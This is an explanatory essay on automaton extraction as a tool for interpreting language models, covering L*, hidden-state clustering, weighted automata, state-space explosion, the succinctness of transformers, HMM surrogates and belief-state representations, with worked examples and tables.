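# Whether automaton extraction can help interpret large language models

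## What is automaton extraction, and what would it say about a language model?

Automaton extraction is a technique for interpreting neural networks that process sequences. It builds a finite-state machine that reproduces all or part of a trained network's behaviour. The machine is a list of states and a table giving the next state for each state and input symbol, so a person can check it line by line, which nobody can do with the network's learned weights.

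Researchers have used automaton extraction since around 1990, mostly on small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. A large language model also reads a sequence, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token. An automaton for all of its behaviour would need far more states than anyone could list, so the realistic targets are narrow behaviours, such as tracking whether a piece of program text is inside a quotation. For such a behaviour, an extracted automaton would list the situations the model treats differently and the inputs that move it from one to another. The automaton is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the trained one. Its fidelity is how often the two give the same output on a stated set of inputs.

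### Automata and their states

The basic machine is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which a DFA has a finite set of states Q, an input alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that takes a state and a symbol to the next state, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The machine reads a string from left to right and accepts it if it finishes in F. A Moore machine replaces the set of accepting states with an output label on every state, drawn from any finite set. A DFA is a Moore machine whose only labels are "accept" and "reject".

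Quotation marks in program text make a good small example. In Python and many other languages a programmer can put a string between single quotes or between double quotes, and the other kind of mark is then an ordinary character inside it. Ignoring escaped characters, three states are enough:

| Current state | Reads `'` | Reads `"` | Reads anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside a string | Inside single quotes | Inside double quotes | Outside a string |
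| Inside single quotes | Outside a string | Inside single quotes | Inside single quotes |
| Inside double quotes | Inside double quotes | Outside a string | Inside double quotes |

The machine starts in the state "outside a string". On the text `"it's"`, it moves to "inside double quotes" at the first double quote, stays there through the apostrophe, and returns to "outside a string" at the last double quote. With the state names as output labels, it is a Moore machine. If "outside a string" is the only accepting state, it is a DFA that accepts text in which every string is closed.

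The Myhill–Nerode theorem explains why there are exactly three states. Two prefixes are equivalent, and so share a state, if every continuation has the same result after both. The prefixes `x = 'ab` and `f("n", 'c` share a state, even though they differ in length and content and the second already contains a finished double-quoted string. After either one, a single quote closes the open string, a double quote doesn't, and whatever follows has the same effect. The prefixes `x = 'ab` and `x = "ab` differ by only one character but need separate states, because the continuation `'` closes the open string in the first and not in the second. The theorem states that the number of equivalence classes equals the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language, and that a DFA exists only if this number is finite. A state therefore represents what a system must keep from the input so far to treat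 every possible continuation correctly.

Language models produce probabilities, which neither kind of machine can express directly. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) first defines a language model informally as a collection of probability distributions, one for each string so far, over the next symbol or the end of the text. The corresponding machine is a weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers. It computes the weight of a string by multiplying the numbers along the path that reads it, and if several paths read the same string, it adds their products. Suppose that outside a quoted string, a single quote comes next with probability 0.04 and the text ends with probability 0.02, while inside single quotes, an ordinary character comes next with probability 0.89 and the closing quote with probability 0.1. If `a` stands for any ordinary character,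 the text `'a'` has probability 0.04 × 0.89 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.00007.

Myhill–Nerode equivalence is close to useless for a language model unless the researcher simplifies the inputs and outputs. Otherwise, two prompts would share a state only if the model gave exactly the same probabilities for both after every possible continuation, and hardly any two prompts will pass that test. To simplify the inputs, the researcher uses an input abstraction, which maps tokens to the few symbols the automaton reads. This takes some care even for quotation marks, since one token can contain both a bracket and a quote. To simplify the outputs, the researcher needs a rule that turns probabilities into labels, for instance by comparing the probabilities of the two closing marks. These choices limit what the automaton can describe. The quotation machine cannot represent whether a string contains French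 or a file path, even if the model treats the two very differently.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

One way to extract an automaton from a network requires little more than being able to run it. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an unknown DFA from a teacher that answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner requests the label of one string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the proposal is wrong.

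The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is a prefix, each column is a suffix, and each cell holds the label of the prefix followed by the suffix. Rows with identical entries become one state. The columns are a finite sample of the continuations in the Myhill–Nerode definition, and the algorithm adds more as needed.

For example, suppose the learner is trying to recover the quotation machine, where "accept" means that every string is closed. It starts with the empty suffix as its only column, and finds that the empty text and an ordinary character get "accept" while a lone `'` and a lone `"` get "reject". After a few more queries, it proposes a machine with two states, open and closed. In this machine, a single quote ends any open string and a double quote ends none, because the learner has so far tried extending only `'`. The teacher returns the counterexample `""`,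 which is a properly closed string. The learner adds the suffix `"` as a second column, and the rows for `'` and `"` now differ because `'"` leaves a string open and `""` does not. The learner makes the two rows separate states, fills in the remaining cells, and proposes the correct three-state table.

The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, bounds the number of queries the learner needs. If the smallest automaton for the language has m states, the learner needs at most m equivalence queries. It also needs at most m²(1 + |Σ|) membership queries, where |Σ| is the number of symbols, plus a small term that depends on the length of the counterexamples. With three states and three symbols, the main term is 36. With three states and raw tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it is about 900,000. Avoiding that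 increase is much of the practical reason for using an input abstraction.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. They answered membership queries by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because no one can compare a network with an automaton on infinitely many strings. They approximated these queries with a second, coarser automaton, built by dividing the network's hidden activation space into regions. When the two automata disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the automaton proposed by L* was wrong, the string was a counterexample, and otherwise the regions were too coarse and they split one. Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either one matches the network, and the stated aim was only behaviour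 "observably equivalent" to the network's.

In 36 of 54 experiments with small random automata as targets, the procedure recovered exactly the language on which the network had trained. Another network, trained on simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet within seconds the extraction found that it accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. The extraction never produced a usable automaton for this network. After about three minutes, its proposed automaton had 134 states and close to random accuracy on the training set, and Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned. The method can therefore find errors that a test set misses even when it fails to produce a usable automaton.

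### Clustering the hidden activations

In the older approach, the researcher records hidden activation vectors while the network processes strings, groups vectors that lie close together, treats each group as a state, and notes which state follows which on each symbol.

Recurrent networks suit automaton extraction well because they update their state in the same way as a DFA. At each step, the network computes a new hidden vector from the old one and the current symbol, s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t)). A DFA's rule has the same form, q(t+1) = δ(q(t), x(t)), but its states come from a finite list instead of a continuous space. Everything the network retains about the input is in one fixed-length vector, so a researcher knows where to find the state and can read a transition from any two successive vectors. L* does not depend on access to this vector, but the equivalence check of Weiss and colleagues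 does, since it follows the vector from one region to the next.

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried the approach on a random ten-state grammar that they had not looked at beforehand. They trained networks with six or ten hidden neurons on 1,000 strings, extracted automata, and picked the small one that kept reappearing across different runs and settings, which matched the grammar. The networks still made errors, usually on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the automaton made none. This is useful for recovering the grammar, but it is a defect when the goal is to understand the network, because the automaton leaves out the network's mistakes.

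*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes the procedure in detail. Omlin and Giles cut each neuron's range into q equal intervals, so that N neurons give q^N regions. Starting from the network's initial vector, they fed in every symbol, created a state for each region reached for the first time, and continued from the first vector to reach it. They stopped when no new regions appeared, then merged redundant states with a standard algorithm. The choice of q is a weakness because different values can produce different automata from the same network. Several of these may fit all the training data, so Omlin and Giles needed a further rule for choosing among them. The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of neurons. When Weiss and colleagues tried the procedure with q = 2, their smallest networks had 2⁵⁰ regions,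 and the extraction often passed 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds.

### What is different in a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector at every token position instead of a running state. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that people call this sequence of vectors a residual stream because each layer adds to the vectors without replacing them. Each layer has two main parts. A small feed-forward network often transforms features or retrieves facts, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Attention moves information between positions, so the model at token 500 can draw directly on token 3. The information available to the model about the past is therefore spread over all the earlier positions, and it grows with the text.

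This design has a practical motive. If a model tracks a state indefinitely and updates it by an arbitrary rule, each step has to wait for the one before. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that this dependency rules out processing all positions of a sequence in parallel during training. Parallel processing is a large part of what makes transformers efficient to train.

L* carries over easily to transformers in one respect, because membership queries need only the model's outputs. Clustering requires choosing which vector to cluster, and Adriaensen and Maene use the activations just before the final step that turns them into output scores. In their description, a recurrent network implements δ one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer maps the whole prefix to a state at once, which corresponds to applying δ repeatedly from the start. The states may not show up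 in the final activations, though. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, states merged in the attention pattern and not in the hidden vectors.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a recurrent network with running accumulators can compute the self-attention of a decoder-only transformer exactly. (In this design, the usual one for language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.) A weighted automaton can then approximate that recurrent network. This is useful for verification, where the goal is to match behaviour. But the proof constructs a second machine with the same outputs, so it is not evidence that the trained transformer stores anything in accumulators.

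### Probes, circuits and interventions

Other methods look directly for state inside a model. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen variable from a model's activations. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained recurrent networks on about 500 regular languages and used probes to predict the state of each language's smallest DFA from the hidden vector. Accuracy was generally not very high and fell as the DFA grew. It improved when they merged a few DFA states into "superstates", which suggests that the networks kept coarser distinctions than that DFA makes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

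A circuit is the set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares finding circuits to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers test a proposed circuit with interventions, which are changes made during a run to see whether the output depends on a component. One intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or by substituting its value on another input from the same task.

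Activation patching uses three runs. For the quotation example, the researcher would run the model on `x = 'ab` and then on `x = "ab`, saving the activations. The third run would use `x = 'ab` again, but with one activation replaced by its value from the double-quoted text. If a double quote then becomes the more likely closing mark, that activation carries information about which kind of string is open, and the model uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some researchers count ablation as patching too, and proposes keeping the word for swaps of this kind.

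### Matching the output and describing the computation

An automaton can agree with a network on every string tested and still be a poor account of what happens inside it. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) found an early example in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained a recurrent network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar. The network then classified 70,000 random strings without an error, and its hidden activations formed clusters that matched the nodes of the grammar's automaton. Networks with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same tests, but their activations no longer separated clearly by node. They tended to represent different paths to the same node differently, a distinction that the automaton discards and the task does not need.

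With transformers, the gap between the extracted table and how the network computes its answer can be wider. A recurrent network could solve the quotation task by carrying "inside double quotes" forward in its hidden vector. A transformer could keep no such label and recompute the answer at each position by attending to the earlier quotation marks. If both always gave the right answer, L* would return the same three-state table for both, and a researcher would have to intervene on their activations to tell them apart. Suppose the researcher changes the activation that encodes the open string at one position and leaves the text alone. In the recurrent network, the error persists, and later outputs follow the table from the wrong state. In the transformer, the output is wrong at that position but right again at the next, because the model recomputes the answer from the unchanged quotation marks.

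## How many states would an automaton need to describe natural language?

The quotation machine needs only three states because it ignores almost everything in the text. An automaton for all of a language model's predictions would have to track anything that might affect a later word, such as the language of the text, the names in a story, the user's question and the brackets still open. Any value of one variable can occur with any value of another, so the automaton would need a state for each combination, and the number of states would multiply with each added variable. Computer scientists call this growth state-space explosion.

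### Treating the whole context as the state

In a trivial sense, every language model is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed vocabulary of V tokens and a context window of K tokens, the longest text it can take as input. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, so each can have its own state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes this machine as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each step the model adds a token to the end, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

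The chain has V + V² + … + V^K states, or roughly V^K, where V is the vocabulary size and K is the context window in tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which gives about 10^4814 states, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Almost all entries in the transition table would be zero, since each text can lead to only V others. Even so, Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9632 nonzero entries for the larger GPT-3, whose training data had about 5 × 10^11 tokens.

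They also built an example small enough to write out. With a vocabulary of 0 and 1 and a window of three tokens, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible strings, and each is a state. They trained a small GPT-like model on a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit depended on the sum of the previous three, then prompted it with each of the 14 strings to fill in a 14 × 14 table of transitions between states.

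Besides being large, this automaton tells us little about the model. Each state is a text, and the rule for reaching the next state is to add a token and drop the oldest. That rule is the same for every model with the same vocabulary and window, including one with random weights. Only the transition probabilities are specific to the model, and finding them requires running the model on every text. An automaton becomes informative when it merges different texts into one state, because each merger is a claim about which differences the model ignores, but this automaton gives every text its own state.

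Merging prompts only when their hidden activations are identical would also leave one state for each prompt, because different prompts lead to different activations, according to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). To use fewer states, a researcher has to accept some error or narrow the question.

### Brackets and dialogue slots

V^K is only an upper limit, and the smallest automaton for a behaviour could need far fewer states. For some behaviours, such as nesting brackets correctly, we can count exactly how many states are necessary. Dyck-(k,m) is the language of correctly nested brackets with k types of bracket and a nesting depth of at most m. With two types, `( )` and `[ ]`, the string `([])[]` belongs to the language and `([)]` does not.

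If a prefix can still grow into a correct string, removing its matched pairs leaves a list of open brackets in order. For `([](`, the list is `((`. Two prefixes with the same list are equivalent, because completed pairs do not affect what may follow. If the lists differ, the prefixes are not equivalent, because closing the first list's brackets in reverse order completes the first prefix but leaves the second incomplete or makes it incorrect. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest DFA therefore has exactly one state for each list, plus a reject state for prefixes that no continuation can repair.

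There are k^d lists of length d, since each position can hold any of the k types. The length runs from 0 to m, so the number of states besides the reject state is 1 + k + … + k^m. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of three, this is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.

| Bracket types | Maximum depth | States besides the reject state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,047 |
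| 20 | 3 | 8,421 |
| 20 | 10 | about 1.08 × 10^13 |

Twenty types and ten levels are realistic, since web pages use dozens of kinds of tags that open and close like brackets, and often nest them more than ten deep. The automaton for this case would have about ten trillion states, too many for anyone to read or for L* to find. For two types and a depth of three, the automaton has 16 states, including the reject state, and four symbols, so the bound on L*'s membership queries is 16² × 5 = 1,280, apart from the small term for counterexamples. For 20 types and a depth of ten, the same bound is about 4.8 × 10^27 queries, which would take 150 billion years at a billion per second.

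Counts of this size also arise without any nesting. A dialogue system that books restaurants tracks slots, which are fields such as the cuisine, area and number of guests. Ten slots that are each either empty or filled with one of 20 values have 21^10 combinations, about 1.7 × 10^13. If the user can ask the system to repeat any slot, no two combinations can share a state, because the correct answer would differ for at least one slot. An eleventh slot would multiply the total by 21.

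Neither task is difficult. A program can track the brackets by storing at most ten symbols, and it can record the slots in ten fields. The totals are so large because a DFA needs a separate state for every combination. A description that split the state into parts would be far shorter.

### The succinctness theorem

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that a small transformer can require an even more disproportionately large automaton. They measured the size of each by the number of bits needed to write it down, and showed that transformers can be "doubly exponentially more succinct than finite automata". For a certain family of languages, one for each n, the size of the transformer needed to recognise the language grows only polynomially in n, while the size of the smallest automaton grows at least as fast as 2^(2^n). The value of 2^(2^n)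 is 65,536 at n = 4, about 4.3 billion at n = 5, and about 10^308 at n = 10.

The transformers in the proof use a simplified kind of attention, in which each position copies information from the single position with the highest score. (Ordinary attention takes a weighted average over many positions.) The proof starts with a transformer that checks whether a string counts correctly. Suppose the string consists of blocks, each with a four-bit number, a letter and a separator:

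`0000a#0001b#0010c# … #1111b#`

At each separator, the transformer attends to the previous separator and compares the numbers beside the two. The later number is one greater if some bit has changed from 0 to 1, every bit to its right has changed from 1 to 0, and every bit to its left is the same. The transformer also checks that the string starts at 0000 and ends at 1111, so it accepts only strings that count through all 16 numbers. With n bits instead of four, the transformer is only slightly larger, but the shortest string it accepts contains 2^n numbers.

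Bergsträßer and colleagues reach the second exponential by using this counter to number the cells of a grid. The string now contains many rows, one after another, each with about 2^n numbered cells. From any cell, attention can find the most recent cell with the same number, which is the one directly above it, so the transformer can check each row against the row before. The rows record the run of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, as it counts upwards through every 2^n-bit number. There are 2^(2^n) such numbers, so the shortest string that records the whole count is at least 2^(2^n) symbols long.

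If an automaton accepts any string at all, it accepts one that is shorter than its number of states. When it accepts a string at least that long, it visits some state twice, and cutting out the part between the two visits leaves a shorter string that it also accepts. An automaton whose shortest accepted string has length 2^(2^n) must therefore have more than 2^(2^n) states.

Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that this is the worst case, since any transformer of this kind with fixed numerical precision has an equivalent automaton that is at most doubly exponentially larger. The limit for recurrent networks is only singly exponential, because a network that stores D numbers of p bits each has at most 2^(pD) states. A transformer can therefore require a larger automaton than any recurrent network of similar size, and recurrent networks are the classic targets of automaton extraction.

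Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a result related to the equivalence queries of L*. Deciding whether two of these transformers recognise the same language is complete for the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, so no efficient method can work in every case. For two DFAs, the same question takes only polynomial time.

The theorem shows that some transformers need enormous automata, but the transformers in the proof are very unusual. At n = 5, the shortest string that the transformer accepts is at least 4.3 billion symbols long, so an automaton with a single reject state would match it on any input that a person is likely to try. Whether training ever produces transformers this compact is an open question, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. They also leave open whether the result holds for ordinary attention. For language models, the theorem therefore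 rules out a general guarantee that a small automaton exists, but it does not give an estimate of how many states a particular trained model would need. The bracket and slot counts are better evidence for that number because they come from things that real text contains.

### What finite-state models have achieved on real text

An inexact surrogate can also be useful, and researchers have tried several kinds of finite-state model on natural language. Most of this work predates 2025 and used networks that are now obsolete, but the difficulties researchers met come from the text as much as from the networks.

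In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) studied one recurrent network that sorted news titles into seven categories and another that separated toxic comments from harmless ones. They recorded each network's output probabilities after every word and grouped similar outputs into 40 states for the titles and 20 for the comments. They then counted how often each word moved the network from one state to another.

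Most of the transition table was empty. The news data had 20,317 different words but only 205,927 words in total, and a few common words made up much of that total. Wei and colleagues used Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, to estimate that the median word occurred about twice. An automaton with 40 states needs a transition for that word from each state, but the data can supply at most two. They called this problem transition sparsity, and adding states makes it worse. In an extended study, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised the number of clusters from 10 to 50, and fidelity fell steadily for the two simplest ways of handling missing transitions.

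The other difficulty was lost context, since a state that records only the current output does not record how the network arrived there. The remedy was to let the automaton stay in its current state with a fixed probability, whatever the next word was. This keeps some information about earlier words, but their influence decays exponentially. With the probability of 0.4 used for news titles, a decision made five words earlier contributes only about 0.6% of the current state. The table gives the fidelity of the automata on test data.

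| Treatment of missing transitions | News titles | Toxic comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fill with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Give every state equal probability | 60% | 86% |
| Estimate from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| Estimate from similar states, keep some context and generate extra sentences | 84% | 94% |

These are good results for such small automata, but they only had to reproduce a choice among seven categories or between two, so they could ignore most of what each sentence said. Predicting the next word depends on far more of the content.

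Hidden Markov models (HMMs) are closely related to weighted automata and can be used to predict the next word. At each step, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, produces a word with probabilities that depend on that state, and moves at random to another state. In *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*, Chiu and Rush (2020) trained HMMs with up to 65,536 states directly on text. To keep the computation manageable, they divided the states into groups and allowed each word to come from only one group. Their main model had 32,768 states in 128 groups, so only 256 states were possible after any given word.

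They measured prediction by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model predicts as well, on average, as a uniform guess among 100 words, so lower is better. The comparison includes a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, and two LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-gram model | 141.2 | 234.3 |
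| HMM with 32,768 states | 116.0 | 158.2 |
| Small LSTM | 88.8 | 117.5 |
| Larger LSTM (AWD-LSTM) | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The HMM was much better than earlier ones. Its perplexity on the validation set of Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words, was 125.0, compared with 284.6 for an earlier 900-state model. But an LSTM with a third of its parameters did better, and on the test set the HMM was about one bit per word worse than a larger LSTM. Perplexity kept improving up to 65,536 states, though each increase helped less than the one before. LSTMs are themselves much weaker than current transformers, so a finite-state model would have a larger gap to close today.

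More recently, researchers have trained HMMs to imitate language models. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) trained HMMs on text generated by GPT-2 Large and Google's Gemma-2B, then used them to steer those models away from toxic language. For each possible next token, the HMM estimates how likely the rest of the text is to be harmless, and the method adjusts the language model's probabilities accordingly. With GPT-2 Large, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic fell from 25.4% to 1.6%, and generation took only about 10% longer. However, the language model still generated the text, and the HMM only had to roughly forecast one property of it, which an HMM can do well enough while missing most of what the language model captures.

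*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a hidden Markov model's predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" with its predictions after the same words with "employee" in place of "coach". The predictions were almost identical, although "season" and "game" are much more likely after "coach". One bit could record this difference, but a text contains a great many such differences, and an automaton's states have to cover their combinations.

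Their solution was to set the HMM's starting state using the language model's hidden vector. A small added layer turns this vector into probabilities over the HMM's states, and the HMM then predicts the continuation from there. This reduced perplexity by roughly 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. Adding states was less effective. An HMM with 16,384 states and a restricted transition table did not do significantly better than one with 1,024 states and a full table, which took a similar amount of computation. The hybrid is a better surrogate for forecasting but less useful for interpretation, because the language model now turns the text so far into a state, which is the step that an extracted automaton should explain.

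N-gram rules come closer to a transformer's predictions. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) used rules that predict the next token from how often each token followed similar text in the training data. A rule can keep each of the last few tokens, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly these words, while another allows any word in place of "tired". For each context, Nguyen selected, from all the rules using up to seven tokens, the one whose predictions were closest to the transformer's. That rule's most likely token matched the transformer's in 79% of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and in 68% on Wikipedia.

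All of these rules depend only on the last seven tokens, so a finite automaton could store their predictions with one state for each sequence of seven tokens. TinyStories has 480 million tokens, so it contains at most 480 million such sequences. But the automaton would have no way to choose which rule to use, because Nguyen selected the best rule by looking at the transformer's prediction. For this reason, Nguyen calls the rules a description of the predictions, and says that an explanation would have to predict in advance which rule applies. So 79% is an upper limit on what an automaton using these rules could achieve without a way to choose between them.

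### Counting only the likely contexts

Supporters of finite-state descriptions can object that V^K includes nonsensical sequences of tokens, which an automaton doesn't need to cover. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument by contrasting "The cat sat on the mat", a realistic context, with "Mat the on sat cat the", an unrealistic one. It estimates the number of meaningful contexts as V × b^(K−1), where b is the effective branching factor, meaning the number of tokens that can plausibly come next.

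They give no measured value for b, but the implications of different values are easy to see for a model with GPT-2's vocabulary and context window.

| Branching factor b | Contexts of 1,024 tokens |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | about 5 × 10^1027 |
| 2 | about 5 × 10^312 |
| 1.1 | about 10^47 |
| 1.003 | about 1 million |

The reduction from 10^4814 is enormous but still far from enough. To get down to a million contexts, the text would have to be almost completely predictable from its first token. Chatbots have a smaller branching factor than the models they come from. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor from the average entropy of a model's output, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment training sharply concentrates the probabilities early in a response. But this applies only to the text the chatbot writes. An automaton would also have to read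 what users write, which alignment training doesn't make more predictable.

These figures count contexts, and many contexts could share a state, so the number of states might be much lower. In the slot and bracket examples, all contexts that can share a state have already been merged, and considering only common cases greatly reduces the number of states. If users never fill more than three of the ten slots, the number falls from 1.7 × 10^13 to 978,201. If brackets of 20 types never nest more than three deep, 8,421 states are enough. A computer can easily handle automata of this size, but a person still cannot read them.

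Leaving out rare inputs also removes some of the reasons for extracting an automaton. An automaton built only for common inputs would miss errors like `25.net`, an invalid address that Weiss and colleagues' email network accepted.

The other way to reduce the count is to accept approximate predictions, but this has a limit that applies to ordinary text and not only to the worst case. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that a model with N states can carry at most log₂ N bits of information from the past to the future, because its current state is all it retains of the past. An HMM with 65,536 states can therefore carry at most 16 bits. If the first half of a document contains 100 bits of information about the second half, this HMM must lose at least 84 of them, and encoding the second half with its predictions would take at least 84 more bits, on average, than with the best possible predictions.

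Each additional bit of information that an automaton must carry forward from earlier text doubles the number of states it needs. *L²M* (2025) tests a conjecture that the information shared by two adjacent blocks of text grows as a power of their length. Using language models to approximate the true probabilities of text, it finds a clear power law. If the power were one half, for example, blocks four times as long would share twice as much information, which would square the number of states needed. An automaton that needed 65,536 states for the shorter blocks would need about 4.3 billion for the longer ones. Accepting a fixed amount of error lowers these numbers but doesn't stop the growth.

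A researcher can reduce the count much further by asking a narrower question, as with the quotation marks, but only some narrower questions do this. With 20 types of bracket and a depth of at most ten, if the input abstraction maps all opening brackets to one symbol and all closing brackets to another, the automaton tracks only the depth and needs 11 states and a reject state. An automaton that reports which type of open bracket is innermost still needs about 10^13 states, even though the answer has only 21 possible values, including "none". When the innermost bracket closes, the one around it becomes the innermost, so the automaton has to remember the whole list of open brackets.

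## Can the state be split into parts or made continuous instead of listed?

A program can track 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, by storing ten symbols, while an automaton needs about 10^13 states. We can make the automaton's description similarly short by splitting the state into parts, each with its own small automaton, or by replacing the list of states with a vector of numbers that changes with each new symbol. Both descriptions are far shorter than the full list, but a vector is much harder to read than a table of states.

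### Several small automata instead of one

The restaurant system with ten slots is easy to split. A single automaton would need 21^10 states, while ten automata, one for each slot, need 21 states each, or 210 in total. Each one reads every message and changes state only when the message fills, changes or clears its slot. Together, their current states give exactly the state of the single automaton. A person could check all ten tables.

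Brackets are harder to split because a closing bracket affects only the innermost open one, and finding it requires knowing the depth. One automaton with 11 states can count the depth, and ten others, one per level, can each use 21 states to store the type of bracket open at that level, or "empty". If the depth is three and a bracket opens, the automaton for level four stores its type. When a bracket closes, the automaton for the current level checks that the types match. This takes 221 states, plus a reject state, instead of 10^13. However, the ten automata have to read the counter as well as the text, so nobody can understand one of them in isolation.

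In both examples we knew the parts in advance, but a trained model doesn't come with a list of them, and the text often leaves their values uncertain. Researchers who look for parts inside a transformer therefore start from probabilities.

### Belief states

A belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states of a process, given the symbols so far. Anyone who knows the probabilities of an HMM can compute it from the HMM's output. Let b be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Let Tₓ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting from state i, produces the symbol x and moves to state j. After the symbol x, the new belief is

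b′ = bTₓ / sum(bTₓ)

where dividing by the sum of the entries makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a process has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces its current state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no information would update their beliefs about the state as follows.

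| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Longer strings keep producing new beliefs, and different beliefs lead to different predictions, so a deterministic automaton that tracked them exactly would need infinitely many states. But each belief is only three numbers, and two of them determine the third, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state.

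Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on Mess3, a three-state process of this kind. The possible beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal in the triangle. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream at each position and used linear regression to predict the belief from them. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which string, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting procedure.

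A second process produced two random bits and then a third bit, which was 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can have 36 different beliefs, so an automaton with 36 states would be enough. Many of the 36 beliefs give the same probabilities for the next bit and differ only in what they imply about later bits. The transformer still kept them apart, as the Myhill–Nerode definition of a state requires, even though it had trained only on predicting the next bit. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). For this process, the beliefs were spread over several layers, and the last layer alone did not contain them all.

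The match with the exact beliefs is close but probably not perfect. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original study. The error in the beliefs read from their activations fell steadily, roughly as a power law. In one run ten times longer still, the error reached a minimum, rose a little and began to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact beliefs, so its activations may settle on a nearby approximation.

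Probes can also easily recover beliefs from activations that training did not shape. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and found that a linear probe recovered the beliefs about as well from an untrained transformer as from the trained ones. A probe that used only the last four symbols did at least as well as the probes on either kind of transformer, because recent symbols determine most of the belief. The Mess3 evidence is stronger than a single successful probe because the fractal became sharper during training.

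### Beliefs about several parts at once

A version of the state-space explosion also affects beliefs. A process with five parts, each with three states, has 3^5 = 243 joint states. A belief about the joint state assigns a probability to each of them, and because the probabilities add up to 1, specifying the belief takes 242 numbers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* concludes that neither models nor people can track full probability distributions in the general case, because the number of dimensions explodes.

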